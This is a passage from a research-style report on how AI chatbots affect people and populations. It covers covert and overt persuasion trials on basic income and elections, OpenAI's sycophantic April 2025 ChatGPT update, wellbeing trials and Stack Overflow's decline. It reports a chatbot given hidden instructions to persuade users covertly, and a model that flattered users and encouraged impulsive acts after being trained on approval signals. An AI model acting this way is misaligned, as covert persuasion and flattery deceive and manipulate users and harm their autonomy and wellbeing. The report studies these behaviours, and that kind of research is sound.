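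The persuasion was about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money or automation. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's position when a conversation offered a natural opening. It was to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. In the final survey, participants in one of these groups each had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

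| Group | Participants | Chatbot for eight weeks | Chat in the final survey | Shift towards the side argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued covertly | Autumn | 0.034 SD |
| Overt | 632 | Unmodified | Basic income | 0.36 SD |
| Control | 1,106 | Unmodified | Autumn | Comparison group |

Before the final chat, the overt and control groups had almost identical opinions, as expected, because they had received the same treatment. Velez and colleagues therefore combined the two groups when they estimated the stealth effect.

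The researchers also estimated how these shifts would affect a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would move 1% of voters (95% confidence interval −1.6% to 3.7%), and one overt conversation would move 21% (17% to 25%). The stealth effect on attitudes only just passed the planned significance test, and none of the seven weekly surveys detected it. The trial is therefore only weak evidence that stealth persuasion worked at all, though it is good evidence that any effect was small.

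### Why the hidden arguments did so little

Velez and colleagues point out that to be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. A survey experiment ensures the first step by paying people to have the conversation. In ordinary use, the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

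The second step also failed more often. In stealth conversations, the passages about basic income had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Participants whose earlier conversations suggested more openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions changed no more.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap between the two effects. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the hidden instructions affected only people who heard the argument, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. This is twice the average for the whole group but only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. Lack of exposure therefore explains a factor of about two, and weaker or faded messages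 explain the remaining factor of about five.

The effect fading over time probably explains some of that remainder. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, whereas a stealth participant might have heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the day before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, though these people were not a random subset. The overt figure may also be somewhat inflated, because participants answered the same questions just before and just after a chat whose purpose was obvious to them.

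A pilot study on the same service better shows how such effects fade. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media and mental health with the chatbot, which presented either the benefits of social media or a balanced account. The one-sided version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations at first, 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine. The team had planned a similar follow-up for basic income but cancelled it because the initial stealth effect was so small, so nobody knows how long the effect of the overt conversation lasted.

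Even with this restrained campaign, the stealth group was more likely than the control group to find the chatbot biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to be more forceful to have a larger effect, and that its users or outside auditors would then be more likely to catch it.

The experiment could overstate or understate chatbots' influence outside the study. The researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already made up their minds, and they paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them than most people would. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the model to persuade, and an outside group could plant biased material in the sources a chatbot searches.

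### Reach and persuasive power

These results support the argument that exposure now limits AI persuasion more than the models' ability does. Velez and colleagues quote the *Science* study, which had already identified voluntary attention as a critical bottleneck.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, reach a similar conclusion about behaviour. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight persuasion strategies, which raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The choice of strategy may therefore matter less than the number of people who have the conversation.

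In the petition experiments, the strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A trial that measures only opinions, and any forecast based on it, could therefore miss a chatbot's effect on turnout, donations or protest.

Few chatbot conversations concern elections. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of its chatbot Claude, which found that 0.51% of American conversations in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, the user asked for a voting recommendation. But even a small share of conversations can involve many people. If users each have ten conversations a week for the ten weeks before an election, 0.51% comes to about one election conversation for every two users.

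In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, the researcher Felix Simon argues that AI is unlikely to affect election results much in the near future. He is more worried that it could steadily erode trust in institutions. The persuasion trials provide some support for the first claim but do not test the second, because they measure what each person thinks of a candidate or policy after talking with a chatbot.

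### From one conversation to an electorate

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate multiplies four numbers:

average shift = effect per person × share of voters reached × share of the effect that persists × net direction

The net direction is the share of conversations that push one way minus the share that push the other. It is 1 if all conversations push the same way and 0 if they split evenly.

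The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. It found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. If each of them had moved by 3.9 points in the same direction, the average preference in the electorate would have moved by 0.13 × 3.9, or about 0.5 points:

| Average shift on the 100-point scale | All push one way | Three in four push one way | Even split |
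|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A month later, with a third remaining | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0 |

These are points on a preference scale, not shares of the vote. The American experiment's result for voting intentions implies a smaller effect. If a pro-Harris chatbot raises her share by 2.1 percentage points among the people who talk to it, and 13% of voters do, her share of the whole electorate rises by about 0.3 points. Her lead grows by up to twice that, depending on how many of the voters she gains would otherwise have chosen her opponent.

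Half a point is a generous estimate in some ways. The figure of 3.9 comes from likely Trump voters, who had more room to move towards Harris than her own supporters did. They also talked to a chatbot instructed to change their minds, while the 13% mostly asked ordinary chatbots for information. But the estimate could also be too low. The 10-point shifts in Canada and Poland would give 1.3 points, and some voters have many conversations. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a man in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT.

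An average shift of zero can also hide a real change. Rafael Batista, a researcher interviewed by NPR, suggests a chatbot may reinforce the way a voter already leans. If the left-leaning half of users move four points left and the right-leaning half move four points right, the average doesn't change, but the two sides are further apart. Neither a forecast of who wins nor a trial that reported only the average shift would detect this.

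### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation scales up an individual effect and assumes that *c*, the effect of everyone else's use, is zero. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, only 1,422 people had the covert chatbot, too few to affect campaigns or the news. If tens of millions of voters used such a chatbot, four other things could change.

**Rival campaigns.** A party that saw voters drifting towards its opponent would respond with its own chatbot, more advertising or efforts to change what existing chatbots say about it. This would probably shrink the net effect on votes, though both sides might spend more and make more false claims.

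People repeat what they have learned to family and friends. In the 2010 Facebook experiment, friends accounted for about four-fifths of the estimated additional votes. There is no evidence that a chatbot's arguments would spread in the same proportion, and the persuasion trials did not follow participants' friends. If the arguments do spread, the 13% figure understates how many voters a chatbot reaches.

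Chatbots that search the web depend on what others publish. If voters read fewer news sites because a chatbot summarizes them, publishers may cover fewer local races or write for chatbots instead of readers, which would also affect voters who never use AI.

Different newspapers, ads and friends lean in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. If a chatbot leans slightly towards a party or policy, it pushes most of its users in the same direction, and 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). The lean need not be deliberate, and outsiders would struggle to trace it because companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models.

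A very small effect could still matter because the lean is shared. Suppose a chatbot used by 44% of adults had the same effect on a policy question as the stealth chatbot, and moved 1% of its users. Support among all adults would change by about 0.4 percentage points, somewhat more than if a strongly persuasive chatbot reached 13% of voters, as calculated earlier. Given the uncertainty in the 1% estimate, the change could be anything from 1.6 points in the intended direction to 0.7 points in the other. Most people's everyday use would offer fewer chances to persuade them than the experiment did, but a lean could last for years instead of eight weeks.

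A trial on people who already use the politically slanted model would miss most of this effect, because the control group's views would already have shifted in the same direction.

### Chatbot use in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 are hard to use as a direct test because even the number of voters who used chatbots is uncertain. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of these users wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. That is about 3% of all adults.

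Other surveys asked different questions and got higher numbers. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* put the share of voters who would seek information from chatbots at 15%. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of adults said they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, so up to 44% did so at least occasionally. The estimated effect on the electorate varies just as widely:

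| What counts as use | Share | Shift if everyone moves 3.9 points the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Asking how to choose a candidate (Pew) | 3% of adults | 0.1 |
| Seeking information about the 2026 elections (Pew) | 8% of adults | 0.3 |
| Seeking election information from chatbots (Caucus AI) | 15% of voters | 0.6 |
| Ever using chatbots to learn about politics (Verasight) | Up to 44% of adults | 1.7 |

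Pew's figure probably missed some use close to the election. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* found that Americans seek more political information from Claude as elections approach. The effects of these later conversations also have less time to fade before people vote.

The election result does not narrow this range, because a party's vote share also reflects the economy, the candidates, the campaigns and other events that year. A 0.3-point shift caused by chatbots would look the same in the vote count as a 0.3-point shift from any other cause.

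Opinion polls do not supply the missing comparison either. If the election result matches the final polls, chatbots may still have had an effect, because the people polled had been using them too. A result that differs from the polls could come from polling errors. Even a large poll is too imprecise to detect effects this small, since Pew's full sample had a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points.

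Comparing how users and non-users voted would be confounded by factors such as age. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults, and younger people differ from older people politically for many other reasons. The survey also included only 427 such users, which gives a margin of error of 5.7 points. An effect of about two points on voting intentions, as in the American experiment, would be well within that margin.

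Effects on turnout are also hard to detect. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots got facts about voting wrong before the midterms. A voter who goes to the wrong polling place may not vote at all, and the official records would show only that she did not vote.

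## ChatGPT, flattery and mental health

A trial can also miss a harm because it records the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI gave some users a new version of ChatGPT and found that they liked it. The company released it to everyone, then withdrew it within days because it was flattering people and encouraging bad ideas.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. In the next stage, called reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, and the training process scores each answer using several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The model then becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well.

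The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the problem worse.

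OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Its offline evaluations, in which the model answers fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. The safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users in A/B tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back every day.

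But some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions were reason enough to hold back a version with good numbers. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call".

The release reached all users on Friday 25 April. The chatbot praised weak ideas, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions it gives the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

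OpenAI then began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat flaws in a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

The rollback only partly fixed the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version the company restored. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which flattered users less. In October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new model was not connecting with users, and a memo contained a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

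### Why approval was the wrong outcome

In its A/B tests, OpenAI compared users of the new and old versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT. The company mistakenly treated users' approval as a sign that the new version was good for them. Nothing in its account suggests that the comparison itself was faulty.

This was mainly a failure of measurement, not a result of interference between users. A chatbot that flatters someone into a bad decision harms that person directly, so the harm is part of *b*, the individual effect. OpenAI had a valid control group and could have measured such harms, for example by asking both groups a few weeks later about decisions they had made with ChatGPT's help. A larger test of approval would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update. In the job market,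 by contrast, even a perfect measure of each applicant's success would not reveal what happens when everyone has the tool.

Experiments on flattery show that people can like a chatbot without benefiting from it. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, asked 500 Americans to discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the version that agreed. These participants said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

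In a separate three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the flattering version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with other people. A company choosing between these versions by popularity would have picked the one that left people less satisfied with their friends and family. The difference is small, and the researchers had listed this outcome as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

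Measuring approval for longer would help only partly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship with the user, at five strengths.

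In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points, so a test that ended after one session would have overstated their lasting appeal almost threefold.

The same versions also made people sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. Some users can therefore want to return to a chatbot more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues found this pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one produces it in one extra person. A company that used daily visits to measure satisfaction would wrongly count these people as satisfied.

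### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

OpenAI had begun studying its users' well-being before the April update. With the MIT Media Lab, it ran a trial of 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's nine conditions, which paired each of three modes of communication with each of three types of conversation. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They discussed whatever they liked, a set personal topic such as what they felt grateful for, or a set impersonal topic such as the history of technology.

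After four weeks, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive) use. The table gives their estimated differences as regression coefficients. A minus sign means a better outcome.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 | Yes |
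| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.03 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.04 | No |

All these differences are statistically significant but small. People who spent more time with the chatbot also socialized less with others. That finding attracted attention because it suggests that heavy use is harmful, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so someone whose month was going badly may have turned to ChatGPT more often. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which does not account for anything that happened afterwards.

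The results for voice are also less reliable than one would expect from a randomized experiment, because the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot. Voice itself increased that time, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day for text users to 6.16 for users of the engaging voice. Text users who use the chatbot for six minutes a day are therefore unusually keen, and comparing them with typical voice users partly undoes the randomization. The same problem affects the finding that the advantages of voice faded among heavy users. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid it.

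The trial also had no group without a chatbot. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can compare voice with text, but it cannot show whether using ChatGPT makes people lonelier than not using it, because any harm shared by all nine conditions would not appear as a difference between them.

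### Trials that include people without a chatbot

Other researchers have included such a group. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 486 American students. The researchers gave some of them an app called Flourish for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment. Its users reported slightly more positive mood and less loneliness than the control group, but no less depression or anxiety. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company that makes the app. Students on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which can affect their answers.

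*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to talk to Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend, or to play word games. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 21 days of daily chats had no overall effect on the loneliness or relationships of the 183 participants. That sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

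These trials gave people something new, but the most relevant evidence on everyday assistants comes from removing access to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active ChatGPT users and blocked their access to AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 websites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

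Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group met others in person more often. The researchers found no significant change in emotional state or time spent working. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so they probably had not been using it as a friend. Some said that without it they asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues.

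The result is plausible but fragile. The researchers had planned the sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. About 26% of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the final survey, perhaps because the two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6. A reanalysis that adjusted for the uneven dropout gave similar results, but it could adjust only for differences the researchers had measured. Participants also knew which group they were in. But 19% of those who completed the two-week condition used AI anyway, which would make the measured effect too small.

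As in the trials where people left Facebook, participants quit while their friends carried on. This matters if assistants replace small requests for help. A participant who stops using ChatGPT can start asking her friends questions again, but her friends still take theirs to ChatGPT. If each person's use means that others are asked for help less often, the population-level effect on loneliness is larger than the individual effect, and people who never use AI lose some company too. Nobody has tested this by blocking assistants for whole groups of friends or colleagues.

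### Harms too rare for a trial

All these trials measured changes in averages, but the most serious reports concern a few people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. Averages are nearly useless for detecting such rare harms. If a chatbot made one user in 10,000 worse by five standard deviations, a catastrophic decline, the average would move by 0.0005 standard deviations. The margin of error for emotional health in the British trial was about 0.05, a hundred times larger.

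Researchers can instead count cases. For a rare event, the number of people they need is roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share of the control group who have the event, and p₂ is the share of the treatment group who do. The constant 7.85 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives and a statistical power of 80%. The table applies the formula to an event that happens to one person in 10,000 each year without the chatbot.

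| Increase caused by the chatbot | People per group, each followed for a year | Expected cases (control, chatbot) | Extra cases a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (a doubling) | 235,000 | 24, 47 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 785,000 | 79, 118 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 16.5 million | 1,650, 1,815 | 10,000 |

The sample has to grow so quickly because the number of cases varies by chance. With 24 cases expected in one group and 47 in the other, the gap of 23 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of about eight. To distinguish the 10% increase from chance, researchers need thousands of cases.

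The trial by MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. It had less than a 1% chance of including even one case of this kind, so it was almost certain to find none whether or not ChatGPT causes them.

A large company could run a trial of this size. Two groups of 16.5 million would be about 4% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025. But an A/B test compares two versions of the chatbot, and if the company locked one group out entirely, those people could switch to a competitor. If the suspected harm is real, the trial would also cause about 165 extra cases. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve that for a condition as serious as psychosis.

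OpenAI would also need to know which users had become ill. Parikh and colleagues note that in early 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on users' medical records. For users who have not shared their records, OpenAI would have to infer illness from what they type. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that when a condition affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

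Suppose a detector catches every real case and wrongly flags one healthy user in 1,000. Among a million users, it flags 100 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. If the chatbot doubles the real cases, the total rises from 1,100 to 1,200. To detect that change, the company would need about 1.8 million people per group, compared with 235,000 if the detector made no false flags.

### Distressed users and the selection problem

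OpenAI has used such detectors to count users in distress. In October 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of people active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two.

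The counts show how many people a better response might help, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Some of these users would have been just as ill without it, and OpenAI has no matching count for people who don't use chatbots. Parikh and colleagues compare research based only on platform data to studying smoking using data from people who buy cigarettes.

Case reports have a similar limit. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that they cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. They can reveal how a chatbot might make an illness worse, and a transcript can show what it told the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose delusions a chatbot appeared to reinforce, but the doctors regarded the chatbot as one of several influences and not the main cause.

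Surveys do include non-users. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, the odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher among those who used AI daily. But people in distress may seek out chatbots, which could also explain the association. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents* reports that 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 40% of those received no mental health care. A free chatbot that is always available might well appeal to them.

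This kind of selection can produce large differences by itself. Suppose 18% of teenagers are depressed and chatbots have no effect on depression. If half of the depressed teenagers and a tenth of the others ask a chatbot for support, 52% of those who ask are depressed, compared with 11% of those who don't. In a survey, depression would be nearly five times as common among users as among non-users.

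*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that heavier chatbot use in general was associated with higher well-being, but use for companionship was associated with lower well-being. Using chatbots for companionship may be harmful, or lonely people may be more likely to do so. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review of research on teenagers, suggests that distress and chatbot use may each increase the other.

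### Following teenagers and searching health records

A cohort study, which follows the same people over time, can at least establish whether chatbot use or depression came first. Parikh and colleagues outline one for teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. Researchers would measure their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and phone logs, and record who develops depression. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.

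Depression is common enough to study in this way. If 10% of non-users became depressed within a year and chatbots raised this to 12%, researchers would need roughly 4,000 teenagers in each group. Selection would remain the main difficulty. Many depressed teenagers receive no care and are probably undiagnosed, so some would enter the study already ill. A questionnaire at the start would identify most of them, but not teenagers whose mood was just beginning to fall.

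Use and mood also affect each other during the year. A teenager might feel low in March, use a chatbot more in April and feel worse in May. If researchers ignore her mood in March, they may blame the chatbot for a decline that had already begun. But if they adjust for mood throughout the year, their estimate may leave out harm that the chatbot caused earlier. Statistical methods for exposures that change over time can handle both problems by weighting each person according to how likely she was to use the chatbot, given her history. These methods work only if researchers have measured everything important in that history.

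The chatbot also changes over time. A teenager who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 would have talked to the flattering April version, the slightly less flattering one that replaced it, and GPT-5. A cohort study would therefore have to record which version people used and when. Most published trials used models that companies have since replaced.

National health registers, which record diagnoses for a whole population, are better suited to rare harms, but even a whole country may be too small. In Denmark, which has about six million people, an event that strikes one person in 10,000 each year would produce about 600 cases. A 10% rise would add 60 cases, while chance alone typically makes two years differ by about 35. Researchers would easily notice a doubling, but would then have to rule out other causes, such as changes in diagnosis, drug use and everything else that affects mental illness.

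Registers also do not record who uses chatbots. Researchers could link them to a survey, as the Danish employment study did with pay records, but a survey of 25,000 people would include only two or three cases a year. Finding enough cases would require usage records, which companies keep private. Parikh and colleagues propose laws requiring companies to share such data, along with registries of AI exposure modelled on the systems that track side effects of medicines. Linked records would include enough cases, which trials do not, but researchers would still have to work out whether months of chatbot use caused a person's illness or were an early result of it.

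## Countries and platforms with and without AI tools

Sometimes one country or website gets an AI tool while a similar one goes without it for a time. Researchers can then compare whole populations instead of individuals, which captures effects that spread between people within each population.

Nobody randomizes which countries or platforms have AI tools, so the studies in this section use difference-in-differences. They rely on three assumptions: that the two populations would have followed similar trends without AI, that people in the comparison group could not get the tool some other way, and that nothing else that mattered changed in only one of the populations at the same time.

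### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and volunteers answer them in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates how ChatGPT's release in November 2022 affected the site by comparing it with four similar sites. Two were its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics.

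Over the next six months, Stack Overflow averaged 15% fewer posts than expected from the other sites' trends (95% confidence interval roughly 5% to 24%). The gap widened as more people adopted ChatGPT, and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

Stack Overflow had been shrinking since 2016, so a fall alone would not show that ChatGPT was responsible. But Stack Overflow and the comparison sites had moved in similar ways during 2022, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own long-term trend. Some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. This makes the estimated effect too small, so the researchers call 25% a lower bound. Leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites did not overturn the result. Burtch and colleagues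 used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks.

The four sites soon could no longer show what happens without AI, because models at least as good as the original ChatGPT became available in Russia and China, and models improved at mathematics. The researchers therefore ended their analysis in May 2023.

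They also analysed a survey of 89,184 developers from that month. Those who used ChatGPT were only 2.7% less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week than similar developers who did not. This gap is much smaller than the fall in posts, partly because the survey recruited people who still used the site. Non-users may also have been posting less. Experienced members cut back more on answers than on questions, and the researchers suggest that answering brought less recognition as the audience shrank. Comparing users with non-users would miss that effect because it applies to both groups.

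### Which questions disappeared

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no sign in the first six months that ChatGPT had replaced only bad questions, a loss that might have mattered little to the site. Posts received about the same mix of upvotes and downvotes as before, and experienced members cut their posting as much as inexperienced ones.

Votes do not measure difficulty, however, and later data show that questions became harder on average. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to classify 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, advanced questions rose from 15% to 54% of the total, while basic ones fell from about a third to 7%. Easy questions declined mainly in topics that the site already covered well, where a model would have had the most text to learn from.

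Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge "persists" while easy knowledge erodes. This is true of the share of questions that are complex, but the number of complex questions fell. The site received about 109,000 questions in November 2022 and 4,200 in December 2025. If the shares for Python hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to 2,200, a drop of 86%.

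The people who answer have changed too. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) covers the first year after ChatGPT's release. Members who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers, which increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Members who had mostly answered wrote less, but askers accepted more of what they wrote. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. The site may therefore be losing the people best able to check answers.

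### The site in 2026

By September 2026, fewer than 1,000 questions a month remained, according to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026):

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT released) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These counts leave out deleted questions, so the figures for recent months may fall as more questions are deleted. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gave 1,442 for July 2026, but a later query returned 1,175.

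Between the 2014 peak and ChatGPT's release, the number of questions on the site fell by about 7% a year. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026. AI is the obvious explanation for most of the difference between that figure and the actual number, but no comparison site remains for measuring AI's share.

*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) calls AI an accelerant of the decline, not its sole cause. It notes that Yahoo Answers closed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and that Stack Overflow's moderators went on strike in 2023 and users protested the company's deal with OpenAI in 2024. Both Stack Overflow disputes concerned AI, so any damage they did is arguably part of AI's population-level effect, although no trial of a chatbot would include it.

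Programming may be an unusual case. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found no fall in requests for information on the discussion site Reddit during the first six months after ChatGPT's release. Its data for 2024 and 2025 are harder to interpret because search engines began to summarize answers on the results page in that period, which gives people less reason to visit Reddit, but also showed Reddit threads more prominently.

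### Who loses when a question goes unasked

Suppose a programmer gets an error from a new piece of software. If she asks on Stack Overflow, she waits an hour for an answer, and over the next two years 30 other people find it and save ten minutes each. If she asks a chatbot, she saves the hour, but nobody else can see the answer, so the other 30 people lose a total of five hours.

A trial that gave chatbots to some programmers would record the hour that one programmer saved. It would not detect the five hours that others lost because an answer was missing from the public archive, since programmers in both groups search that same archive. The trial would also probably end before anyone needed the answer.

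One reply is that the 30 people can ask a chatbot too. If it solves their problem as quickly as the old thread would have, they lose nothing, and the website is empty only because programmers have found something better. In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), a senior executive at the company makes a version of this argument, saying that predictions of its demise confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. Stack Overflow's answers help train AI models, so a developer may benefit from them without visiting the site. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions, and developers also reported asking more advanced ones.

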